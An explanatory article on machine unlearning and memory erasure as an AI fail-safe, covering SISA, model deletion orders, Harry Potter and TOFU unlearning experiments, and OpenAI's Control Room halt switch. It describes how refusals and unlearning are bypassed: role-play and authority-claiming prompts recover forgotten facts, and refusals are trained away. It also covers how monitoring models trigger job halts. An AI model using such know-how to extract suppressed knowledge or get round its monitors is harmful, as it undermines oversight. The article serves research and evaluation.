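# Memory erasure as a fail-safe in AI systems

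## What an AI system remembers, and what erasing it would have to achieve

Memory erasure in artificial intelligence means deleting information from an AI system while keeping the rest of the system in use. When the information is in a trained model, researchers call the task machine unlearning, which means changing the model so that it no longer reflects chosen data or knowledge. Privacy law prompted much of the early research. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, but deleting the data from a company's database does not remove it from a model already trained on it. Researchers later applied the same techniques to safety. A model may contain instructions that would help someone make a weapon, or it may have learned false or malicious material in training, and removing that material is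 more attractive than discarding the model.

A fail-safe is a measure that leaves a system in a safe state when something has gone wrong, and it is not obvious that erasure of this sort can serve as one. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) regard privacy as the most viable use of unlearning, since a privacy request concerns specific, identifiable data points. They argue that controlling what a model can do is much harder. This is partly because of where an AI system stores its information and in what form.

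### Four places for one birthplace

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on biographies of invented people, including James Frida Zhu, a native of Shanghai. Suppose Zhu were real and wanted a company to erase this one fact from its AI assistant.

It may be in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that store what a neural network has learned. If the training text included Zhu's biography, the model may produce "Shanghai" for anyone who asks, and it will keep doing so until someone changes the weights.

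It may be in the context, the text the model is currently working from, which includes the user's question, the conversation so far, and perhaps a CV that somebody pasted in. The software that runs the model also caches intermediate results for every word the model has processed, to avoid repeating the work for each new word. Because the results for later words depend on earlier ones, removing the sentence about Shanghai requires cutting it from the text and also discarding and recomputing the results for everything that followed. Clearing the session deletes both the text and the cache.

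The assistant may also have persistent memory, which consists of records that an AI agent (a model set up to carry out tasks over many steps) keeps outside its weights and reads again in later sessions. A record can be as short as one line in a notes file, such as "Zhu, born in Shanghai." Many companies also connect their models to a searchable collection of documents. Software cuts each document into passages, converts the passages into searchable lists of numbers, and builds an index of those lists, so one document produces several derivatives.

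Finally, information can remain in copies, such as backups of the weights and the notes, logs of conversations, stored answers to common questions, duplicates on other servers, and files the agent has written into someone else's system. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to Zhu's. A person's old address passes from a record into a summary of the user's profile, and from the summary into a cached response. Deleting the record leaves the address in the cache, which Xu and colleagues call split forgetting. Restoring an earlier snapshot of the system can bring the address back even after someone has cleaned the cache. When outside parties hold copies, Xu and colleagues do not accept a mere acknowledgement from them as evidence of deletion. They also don't allow an operator to narrow the scope of a request afterwards to exclude the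 component that failed.

Most of these places hold ordinary data. An operator with good records can search them for the word "Shanghai" and delete the matches, though finding every paraphrase and derivative may take a lot of work. The weights cannot be searched in this way.

### How training writes a fact into the weights

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. To train a language model, a program feeds it text and has it assign a probability to every possible next word. The program compares this prediction with the word that actually came next and shifts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, each such step updates millions or billions of weights. A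 fact such as "Zhu: Shanghai" builds up over repeated exposures as small changes to a great many weights, rather than being written into a slot. The same weights also carry the changes made by other sentences.

Zucchet and colleagues followed this process in a small model with eight layers and about 44 million weights. Each invented person had six attributes, among them birthplace, university and employer, which the biographies expressed in varying sentences. The test used phrasings that the model had not met for that person, so a correct prediction showed that the model had stored the fact and had not merely memorised a sentence. Learning went through three phases:

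- The model picked up general statistics, such as how common each birthplace is.
- Its performance then stood still, at the level of an ideal model with no knowledge of any individual. This plateau lasted longer the more people there were, almost in proportion.
- Only after that did the model begin to connect particular people with their attributes.

During the plateau, the model was developing the mechanism for recall. The researchers showed this by restarting training with attention patterns from a model that had already passed the plateau, which made the plateau disappear. (Attention is the part of the network that moves information between words.) Drawing on earlier work, Zucchet and colleagues describe roughly how a finished model recalls a birthplace. An early attention layer gathers the parts of the name, the next feed-forward layers act like a database with the name as the key, and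 a late attention layer picks out the attribute the sentence calls for. The model uses the same attention steps to recall everyone's birthplace and employer, so breaking them would stop it from recalling Zhu's birthplace and most of the other facts it has stored about people.

The comparison with a database suggests that someone could find Zhu's entry and delete it. Meng and colleagues tried something similar in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They garbled the name in the input, restored the network's internal activity piece by piece, and noted which pieces brought back the right answer. The results pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, and the researchers could make the model give a different answer by changing the weights of one such layer.

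Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, then found that they could change a fact by editing layers other than the one where the tracing had located it, and that the tracing results gave no insight into which layer was best to edit. If an edit in one layer can override a fact that the tracing locates in another, a changed answer is weak evidence that the old fact has been deleted.

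The usual explanation for why a stored fact has no single address is superposition. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept gets a pattern of activity across many neurons, and the patterns overlap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming code and proper names, depending on the context. The overlapping patterns seldom interfere because any given text involves only a few of the concepts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) applies the idea to factual recall, arguing that once the facts in the training data outnumber the dimensions available for storing them, the network has to put them in overlapping directions.

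How far this holds in large models is still open. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses. There is also evidence that some features have their own neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that single-purpose and shared neurons can exist in the same layer, and that a network may reserve the single-purpose ones for its most frequent or important features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found small sets of neurons that carry out specific steps, such as getting from a city to the state it lies in. But that is a general step, which the model needs constantly. A private person's birthplace is a rare fact, and rare facts are the most likely to be stored in shared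 neurons. If that is right, much of what people would want to erase is stored where it is hardest to isolate.

Overlap also means that weakening one fact disturbs others. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a finished model on facts about new people, the new training quickly corrupted what the feed-forward layers stored about the old ones. Neural networks therefore lose information easily, but it is hard to make them lose one fact and keep the others that overlap with it.

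### What counts as deletion

An attempt to erase information from a model may only suppress it, meaning that the model stops giving the information although its weights still hold it. If the information is removed, the weights no longer hold it and the model would have to learn it again. A user who asks for Zhu's birthplace and gets "I don't know" cannot tell whether it was suppressed or removed.

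A model's answers can be a poor guide to what was in its training data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then asked about birth cities and other details. Although the training text contained the same kind of facts in both cases, the models answered correctly 96.6% of the time when the biographies had presented each person in several wordings and sentence orders, but only 9.7% of the time when each person had appeared in just one wording.

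Researchers describe unlearning in terms of a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, on which it should stay unchanged. Xu and colleagues divide the training data D into a forget set D_f and the remainder D_r, and the obvious standard of comparison is a model trained from the start on D_r alone. Exact unlearning yields a model that could have come from such training. Training involves chance, for example in the starting values of the weights, so two runs on the same data end in different models. Exact unlearning therefore has to match the distribution of possible results, and giving the same answers to some list of test questions isn't enough.

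This standard is demanding, but it only concerns which data the model was trained on. If Zhu's birthplace also appears in a news article that nobody put into the forget set, a model trained from scratch on the remaining data will still produce "Shanghai", and the unlearning will still count as exact. Xu and colleagues point out that unlearning requests for language models often have this problem, since a fact or an ability may come from records that nobody can list.

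Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights and aims only to resemble a model trained without the data. Most methods search for weights that give a low value to a sum of roughly this form:

J = λ_f · L_f + λ_r · L_r

L_f falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, L_r falls as it gets better on the retain set, and the two λ's set how much each counts. Some methods add a penalty for moving far from the original weights. The sum measures the model's outputs or internal activity on two samples of text. It has no term for whether the weights still hold the fact, so a model can score well by suppressing the fact without erasing it, and researchers who later examined such models found knowledge that was supposed to be gone.

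### What a fail-safe would require

For erasure to work as a fail-safe, and not just as an eventual repair, six things have to hold:

1. Someone notices the problem in time to act on it.
2. Someone can specify the target, that is, say which data, fact or ability has to go.
3. Deletion is fast and complete, and reaches every place where the system holds the information.
4. The rest of the system still works.
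5. The information does not return, whether through clever prompting, further training, a restored backup or inference from what is left.
6. People can check all of the above.

Researchers already test for much of this. Xu and colleagues judge a deletion by how little of the target's influence remains, whether unrelated information and general abilities survive, whether the result withstands attacks and later updates, and whether the tests covered every component. Barez, Fu and colleagues list similar criteria, including the computation required and the difficulty of relearning. Both lists apply only after somebody has noticed a problem and asked for a deletion, but a fail-safe first needs a way to notice the problem.

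The second requirement is easy to meet when erasing a fact such as a birthplace, but hard when erasing an ability. Barez, Fu and colleagues emphasize dual-use knowledge, such as virology or the study of software vulnerabilities, which serves both beneficial and harmful ends. If a developer deletes one route to a dangerous chemical, the model may be able to work it out again from the harmless chemistry it kept. Deleting the harmless chemistry too would prevent this but conflict with the fourth requirement.

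Barez, Fu and colleagues observe that the law treats deletion as a yes-or-no matter, whereas tests on a model can only give degrees of confidence. Xu and colleagues propose a way to turn test results into a yes-or-no verdict. The tester sets thresholds in advance for the remaining influence of the target information, the usefulness of the system and side effects. The system passes only if it meets all of them on every known path to the information, under every attack and at every later date on the schedule. If any test is missing, the claim of deletion is unsupported. Even a pass covers only what the tester thought to test. That may satisfy a privacy regulator, but it gives little assurance where a single recovery of the information could do great harm.

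### Refusing, going back and stopping

Operators have other ways to respond to a problem, and erasure is worth the trouble only where it does better than these.

The method that takes the least work is to train the model to refuse. Developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, in this case examples in which it declines to answer. This deliberately suppresses the knowledge, so developers don't have to find every document that contributed to it. They can also still give a vetted virologist access to a version with looser rules, which erasure would rule out. However, the information remains in the model. Carefully worded prompts get past refusals, and anyone who has a copy of the weights can train the refusals away.

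Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, does remove the information if a version from before its arrival exists and someone knows when it arrived. If the assistant wrote Zhu's birthplace into its notes yesterday, restoring the copy from the day before loses one day of notes. If the fact came in with the original training, the only versions without it may be half-trained models. Rollback also conflicts with erasure, because it depends on keeping old versions, and Xu and colleagues say a deletion has to cover snapshots that can restore the target. A company that wants both has to erase the target from its backups or give some of them up.

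Stopping the system requires the least understanding of what went wrong. OpenAI has built a central switch, called Control Room, for its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the switch halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes the steps. Monitoring models inspect the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and when they find something serious, they send the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests computation, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The delay comes from a cache of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is working to shorten it. The switch covers all of the company's frontier research jobs, while its public products have separate arrangements. *Managing frontier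 AI risk* (2026) describes OpenAI's wider precautions.

Halting a job doesn't require specifying a forget set or knowing whether the problem is in the weights or in the notes. It allows time for a repair but doesn't fix the problem. The job does no useful work while it is halted, and the weights stay exactly as they were.

If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service is back. When an erasure fails, by contrast, the model keeps running with the information still in it, and its operators may well believe that the information is gone.

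## Retraining without the data: the SISA method

The obvious way to achieve exact unlearning of a record is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for every request takes a lot of computation, and the old model stays in use until the new one is ready.

Cao and Yang (2015) introduced the term machine unlearning in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, while looking for a faster method than retraining from scratch. Deleting a record does not remove what a system has already computed from it. A member of their lab lent a laptop to a friend, who searched for the TV show "Jeopardy!", and Google kept sending the owner news about the show even after he deleted the search. Privacy was also already a legal matter. By October 2014, Google had removed 171,183 links under a ruling by the EU's highest court on the right to be forgotten. Article 17 of the GDPR, which covers the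 same right, took effect in 2018.

Cao and Yang were just as interested in security, which is closer to the idea of a fail-safe. An attacker who adds doctored samples to a malware detector's training data can make it miss malicious files until the samples' influence is removed. Cao and Yang therefore judged a deletion by its speed as well as its completeness.

Their method works for models calculated from sums over the training data. A simple spam filter, for instance, counts how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail. To remove an email, a program subtracts that email's words from the counts and recalculates the filter. The result is the same as if the email had never been included. For a reimplementation of Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, retraining took more than a day and the subtraction took less than a second.

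A neural network does not store such sums. Each training step starts from weights that all the earlier steps produced, so the effect of one record depends on the steps before it and influences every step after it.

### Shards, slices and votes

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, accepted that a neural network can only forget exactly through retraining, and tried to make the retraining smaller. Their method is SISA, short for Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated. With a million records, it could go like this:

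1. The operator splits the records at random into 20 shards of 50,000, with each record in only one shard.
2. The operator trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange nothing during training, so a record can affect only one of them.
3. Each shard consists of 50 slices of 1,000 records. The model trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on, and the program saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) after each step.
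4. In use, all 20 models receive the same input, and the answer with the most votes wins.
5. When someone asks for a deletion, the operator looks up where the record is. If it is in slice 30 of shard 7, the operator deletes it, discards that shard's checkpoints from 30 onwards, and resumes training from checkpoint 29. The other 19 models stay as they are.

SISA largely avoids the conflict between rollback and erasure, since the operator knows which records went into each checkpoint.

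The voting is deliberately simple. Bourtoule and colleagues also tried training an extra model to weight the votes, but it improved accuracy only modestly and would itself need retraining whenever someone withdrew a record it had learned from.

### What a deletion costs

One deletion affects one shard, or 5% of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues calculate that with R slices, the average retraining within a shard is 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the full amount, so the checkpoints save less than a third on average, however many slices there are. With 50 slices, a single deletion requires about 3.4% of a complete training run on average.

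Several deletions at once are likely to fall in different shards. With S shards and K random deletions, a given shard escapes one deletion with probability 1 − 1/S and escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

S · (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

If a million records are split evenly across 20 shards, deleting ten at random affects about eight shards, which means retraining on about 400,000 records. Twenty deletions affect about 13 shards, and sixty affect about 19. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the speed advantage over full retraining disappeared once deletion requests exceeded three times the number of shards.

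These figures assume that the operator collects requests and handles them together. Handling ten requests one by one means retraining on about 500,000 records in total, still far fewer than the ten million for ten complete retrainings. For a privacy request, it may be reasonable to wait for a batch. If the record is dangerous, waiting defeats the purpose of erasing it, so the operator has to retrain immediately, even though this means more retraining in total.

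Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices on several sets of data, comparing it with one complete retraining after the same number of deletions:

| Data | Deletions | Speed-up | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63× | under 2 |
| SVHN (photos of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45× | under 2 |
| ImageNet (photos in 1,000 categories) | 39 | 1.36× | 19.45 |
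| Mini-ImageNet (photos in 100 categories) | 4 | 8.01× | 16.7 |

For ImageNet, the loss is in top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is among the model's five best guesses.

The number of deletions, rather than the difficulty of the task, explains most of the difference in speed-up among the first three rows. The researchers deleted about 0.003% of each of these three datasets, so the larger ones had more deletions. By the formula, 8 deletions affect about 7 of the 20 shards and 39 affect about 17. Mini-ImageNet is also a hard task, but it had only four deletions and the largest speed-up of all.

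The loss of accuracy depends on the task. Splitting ImageNet into 20 shards leaves each model with about 64 of the roughly 1,280 photos in each category, while each SVHN model has about 3,000 examples of every digit. With more than 20 shards, accuracy fell by over five points even on the simple tasks.

Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by starting from a model already trained on ImageNet and using SISA only to adapt it to a different set of photos. With ten shards, top-5 accuracy then fell by less than one point. However, this method handles deletions only from the new photos, and removing a picture from the original ImageNet data would require complete retraining.

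An operator who can predict deletion requests can also do better than a random split. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a company with users in three countries, one of which produced far more requests per person than the others. Grouping the records most likely to be deleted reduced retraining but lowered accuracy by about one point (94.4% against 95.7%). They warn that this could make a model less fair if the people asking for deletion are those it already treats badly. A developer could similarly keep doubtful sources in a separate shard, which is close to building a language model with removable modules.

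### How far the guarantee goes

SISA's main strength is that its procedure guarantees the record's removal, so nobody has to search the weights for traces of it. The new model for shard 7 was never trained on the deleted record, and neither were the other 19 models. A relearning test briefly trains a model further to check whether it regains deleted knowledge faster than it learns new knowledge. After SISA, this test should find no advantage beyond what the remaining data provide.

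Differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can affect a model, is weaker in this respect. The limit can be small but not zero, because a model that no record affected would have learned nothing.

The guarantee depends on the operator's honesty. Because training involves randomness, an outsider cannot tell from the weights alone whether the operator retrained the model. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest that operators release their code or that authorities audit it.

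*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) addresses a subtler gap. The proof for SISA holds only if people choose what to delete without regard to the models the operator has published. If someone asks for a deletion because of what a model revealed, the request depends on the earlier training, including how it divided the data, and the proof no longer applies. The paper restores a guarantee by selecting the shards independently of one another. A record can then be in several shards, so one deletion may require retraining several models.

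### Why it suits language models badly

An operator has to set up SISA before training. A large language model is normally a single network trained on all of its text, and nobody can divide it into shards afterwards.

A developer could train 20 separate language models from the start, but each would learn from a twentieth of the text, and producing an answer would require running all 20. *SoK* (2026), a review of unlearning research, reports that using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each deletion but leaves more models to train and maintain, a trade-off that limits the method as models and data grow. Sharding may also interfere with learning facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed several wordings of each biography, and a random split would scatter those across different models.

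Checkpoints alone would work with a single network, but they would save at most a third of the training. Some later versions of SISA retrain only adapters, which are small sets of weights added to an existing model. This takes much less computation, but if the base model stays fixed, it keeps everything it learned in its original training, which for a language model is most of its knowledge.

Repeated information is a more basic problem. The formula for random deletions also applies to documents that repeat the same information. Suppose a hundred documents, spread at random over 20 shards, describe a step in making a toxin. Deleting them affects 19.9 shards on average, so the developer has to retrain almost everything. If the developer's list contains only 95 of them, the new models will learn the step again from the other five, even though the deletion of the 95 is exact. A developer who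 can identify the documents in advance would do better to filter them out before training and train only once.

### Deleting the whole model

Regulators have sometimes ordered a company to delete its models altogether, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces it to 2019, when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms derived from data it had illegally collected from Facebook users.

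The next case involved Everalbum, the developer of a photo app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the app had automatically turned on face recognition for most users, and that the company had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts after promising to delete them. Everalbum settled in 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave it 30 days to delete the photos and videos from closed accounts, and 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with facial and other biometric data from the app's users. A model therefore had to be deleted even if its training data included only one user's photo.

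Deleting a model avoids the hardest parts of unlearning, because nobody has to find where the weights store a face, and no prompt or further training can recover anything from deleted weights. But the company also loses everything the model had learned legitimately, so deletion fails the requirement that the rest of the system keep working. SISA would hardly have helped Everalbum, since every shard would probably have contained data from the app's users.

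Copies can also survive this kind of deletion. Everalbum could keep material that a court or another law required it to preserve, if it told the FTC what it was keeping and why. As proof of deletion, the company had to submit a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could also demand records and interview employees, but the order did not include a technical test.

The FTC had used the remedy in five cases by 2023, according to CyberScoop. One involved a diet app for children, and another involved Amazon's Ring, which had to delete algorithms derived from customer videos it had unlawfully reviewed.

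Other countries have since taken it up. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, ordered Alipay to destroy a model that scored how likely customers of Apple's App Store were to have enough money for their purchases. The payment company Kakao Pay had supplied the data of about 40 million users without their consent, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In June 2026 a Seoul court rejected Kakao Pay's challenge to its own penalties in the case, Edaily reported. In the EU, data protection authorities may order a company to erase an entire model, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's (2024) summary of an opinion by the European Data Protection Board. They have to consider whether erasure is proportionate, including whether the company could retrain the model instead.

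The FTC has become more reluctant to order such deletions. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that they "are viewed as the more extreme measures", although all options remained open. On the same day in March 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the face recognition company Clarifai. The settlement did not require any deletion.

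According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai told the FTC and a member of Congress in April that it had deleted three million photos it received from OkCupid in 2014 and every model trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai did not respond when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted and how long they had been in use.

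## The Harry Potter books and the invented authors: fine-tuning a model to forget

A developer who cannot afford to retrain a language model and does not want to delete it can try to adjust its weights so that it forgets specific material. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) described what they believed was the first effective way to do this for a model that writes text. The two worked at Microsoft and were motivated partly by copyright lawsuits against AI companies. They set out to make Llama-2-7b-chat, a model Meta had released for anyone to download, forget the seven Harry Potter novels. The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour (an hour of work by one graphics processor), compared with more than 184,000 to train the model.

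The simplest approach would be to run training in reverse, so that each step makes the next word of the novels less probable. Eldan and Russinovich give two reasons why this works badly. First, most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. When Harry introduces himself, for example, reverse training on the word "Harry" mainly damages the model's understanding of "my name is". Second, where the text names Harry's best friends, making "Ron" less probable leaves "Hermione" as the most probable word.

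Eldan and Russinovich needed to train the model to predict something other than the books' text. For each word in the books, they wanted to know what a model that had not been trained on them would have predicted, which they called the generic prediction. They had no such model, so they combined two ways of approximating one.

The first was to train a copy of the model further on the novels. This "reinforced" copy was even more inclined to talk about Hogwarts, and the words it favoured more strongly than the original did were probably the ones that came from the books. The formula is

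generic = baseline − α · ReLU(reinforced − baseline)

Here "baseline" and "reinforced" are the scores that the original and the copy give to a possible next word, before the software converts scores into probabilities. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5. With invented scores for three words that might follow "Harry Potter studies", the calculation goes like this:

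| Next word | Baseline | Reinforced | Increase | Generic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 5.0 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 5.0 − 5 × 1.2 = −1.0 |
| art | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 4.0 − 5 × 0.1 = 3.5 |
| law | 3.0 | 2.6 | none | 3.0 |

"Art" now has the highest score, so it becomes the word the model should learn to produce. Without the ReLU, "law" would have risen to 5.0 and ranked first, only because the copy gave it a lower score than the original model did.

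The formula fails when the copy only changes the order of two revealing words. If the copy moves "Hermione" ahead of "Ron", the formula lowers "Hermione" and leaves "Ron" on top. On its own, this technique had no effect on several basic prompts, including the one about Harry's best friends.

The second technique used a dictionary. Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 go through passages of the books and suggest generic replacements for about 1,500 names and expressions, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. They put the replacements into the text and used the original model's predictions for this version as the baseline in the formula. They then fine-tuned the model for roughly 150 steps to give the generic words after the original text, so that it learned to continue a sentence about Harry and Hermione as if it were about two strangers.

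The fine-tuning worked well by the researchers' own measures. The probability that the model would continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" fell from 22% to practically zero. A familiarity score, which measures how often the model's continuations of 300 prompts reveal knowledge of the books, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. The model's scores on seven general benchmarks fell by at most 2.6 percentage points. When asked who Harry Potter was, the fine-tuned model described a British actor, writer and director.

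Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks themselves. For example, when they asked the model for famous fictional schools, it still listed Hogwarts. They released the model and invited other people to look for more.

### What the model still knew

Some of the new answers were false. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) lists answers stating that J.K. Rowling did not write the Harry Potter series, that there was no such series, and that one of the novels was by a Chris Moriarty. Errors like these do little harm when they are about Harry Potter, but a medical assistant that lost part of its knowledge of pharmacology this way might go on giving confident advice, which would be hard to call a safe state.

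Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the model more thoroughly in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They confirmed that its familiarity score had dropped, measuring it at 77% below the original model's, but suspected that the score favored the fine-tuning method. A model gets a high familiarity score only by writing names and terms from the books, which the fine-tuning had taught this one to avoid. So they wrote trivia questions with two possible answers, where the model only had to reply A or B, and most of the gap between the two models disappeared. On trivia questions that called for a short written answer, the altered model did better than the original.

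They also trained simple classifiers to read the right answer from the model's internal activity. For easy questions, this worked as well on the altered model as on the original. The knowledge was evidently still in the altered model, although the test does not show which neurons hold it.

The relearning result is harder to interpret. After fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences, about 10% of the series, the model's familiarity score was close to that of the original Llama 2. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests of this kind teach the model the material again, and 8,000 sentences from the novels contain many names that would raise a familiarity score. A fair test would use the same sentences to fine-tune a model that had not been trained on the books, and measure how much it learned. The trivia questions and the classifiers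 are better evidence because they did not require further training on the novels.

Lynch and colleagues also found damage that the general benchmarks had missed. The model had become less familiar with related subjects, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films.

A more basic difficulty with the experiment is that nobody knows how much information about Harry Potter should remain after successful forgetting. The internet is full of reviews, fan fiction and encyclopedia articles about the books, so a Llama 2 trained without the novels would still have learned about Hogwarts. Eldan and Russinovich noted that the leaks they found revealed nothing beyond what Wikipedia contains. To find out how much should remain, they would have needed to train a second Llama 2 without the books, which would have taken another 184,000 GPU-hours.

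### Two hundred authors who never existed

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) got around this problem in *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) by inventing the facts. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 imaginary authors, covering details such as their birthplace, books and parents' jobs. Since these people do not exist, a model can only have learned about them from this data. The researchers fine-tuned a model on all 200 and then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Making a reference model takes little compute, because it only requires fine-tuning the same starting model on the remaining authors (the retain set).

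The benchmark's main score, forget quality, measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the reference model. The calculation has three steps.

1. For each question about a forgotten author, the tester divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded right answer, after adjusting for length. This is the truth ratio. Suppose Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction. A model that gives this answer a probability of 0.4, and the wrong ones 0.1 on average, has a truth ratio of 0.25. If it cannot tell right from wrong, the ratio will be closer to 1.
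2. The tester does this for both models, which produces two lists of truth ratios.
3. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two lists. It then gives the probability of a gap at least that large if both lists came from the same distribution. This probability, the p-value, is the forget quality.

A forget quality of 0.999 therefore means that the test found almost no difference between two lists of ratios, not that the model has forgotten 99.9% of the material. When the forget set is two authors, each list has only 40 entries. With so few, the gap has to reach about 0.3 before the p-value falls below the usual threshold of 0.05, so a high score is weak evidence that the two models are alike.

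None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried did well. With two authors to forget, forget quality stayed below 0.05 for all four. With more authors, the models that reached a high forget quality had become useless for other things, and some answers were just a single repeated word. The damage was worst for knowledge similar to what the model was meant to forget. In one run with ten authors to forget, the model's answers about the other invented authors got much worse, those about real authors less so, and its general knowledge hardly changed. One would expect this if similar facts share weights.

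### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

One of the four methods was gradient ascent, the reverse training that Eldan and Russinovich had rejected. Ordinary training minimises −log p, where p is the probability of the correct text. Gradient ascent minimises log p on the forget set, and log p has no lower limit, so training never reaches an endpoint. Cutting a probability from one in a thousand to one in a million improves the score as much as cutting it from certainty to one in a thousand, even though the model has already stopped giving the answer at one in a thousand.

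The size of the steps makes this worse. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a simple classifier in which each step changes the relevant weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to a fact. If p is 95%, the step is only 0.05 of its maximum size. Once the fact is gone, the steps reach their maximum size and stay there. The method therefore makes its largest changes when there is nothing left to forget, and every step also changes weights that the model needs for everything else.

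Zhang, Lin and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. The model's usefulness drops to zero and it writes gibberish. Forget quality rises briefly and then falls too, because a model trained without the forget set would still write normal sentences. A developer could stop training just before the collapse, but the right moment varied between cases with no clear pattern.

Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), comes from a method for teaching models which of two answers people prefer. NPO drops the preferred answer and keeps only the unwanted one. Let r be the current probability of the unwanted answer divided by its probability in the original model. The loss is the average over the forget set of

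(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. At the start r is 1. As r approaches zero, the loss approaches zero too, and it cannot go lower.

NPO multiplies each example's gradient-ascent update by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), so the updates shrink as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 1, this factor is 1 at the start, 0.18 when the answer has become ten times less likely, and 0.02 when it has become a hundred times less likely, so an answer that the model has already stopped giving has almost no further effect on the weights. With a very small β, the factor stays near 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent. In a simplified setting, Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

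On TOFU, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set could forget 20 authors with a forget quality above 0.05 and keep most of the model's usefulness. The resulting model answered questions about the forgotten authors fluently but with the wrong facts. The benchmark treats this as correct behaviour because the reference model also has to guess.

NPO limits the damage from continuing the fine-tuning too long, but a model can still reach a low loss by suppressing the facts, and it may lose other knowledge too. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests cannot fully measure how much else methods like NPO make a model forget, and that testers should also have the model write free answers. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025), Ko, Just and colleagues searched for these losses, which can be hard to find.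 In up to 98.7% of their test cases, the unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to questions that the original model could answer.

### A score of 0.999 and a correct answer

TOFU has become what *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models, so it matters whether a high forget quality means that the facts are out of reach. On 30 November 2026, Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) presented a study of this question by researchers from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The full results are in a paper from August by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*

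They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on all 200 authors and applied six methods to it. Two of these only add something to the model's input, such as examples with wrong answers. Their forget quality was 0.266 and 0.405 for forgetting two authors, and almost zero for forgetting twenty. The other four methods change the weights. They are NPO, its variants SimNPO and AltPO, and RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activity on the forget set.

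Gupta and colleagues then tried to recover the facts about two forgotten authors from these four. A second language model wrote eight kinds of prompt for each of the 40 questions and rewrote the ones that failed. Some prompts used role play or claimed special authority, while others presented the question as multiple choice. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it contained, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

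| Method | Forget quality (two authors) | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |

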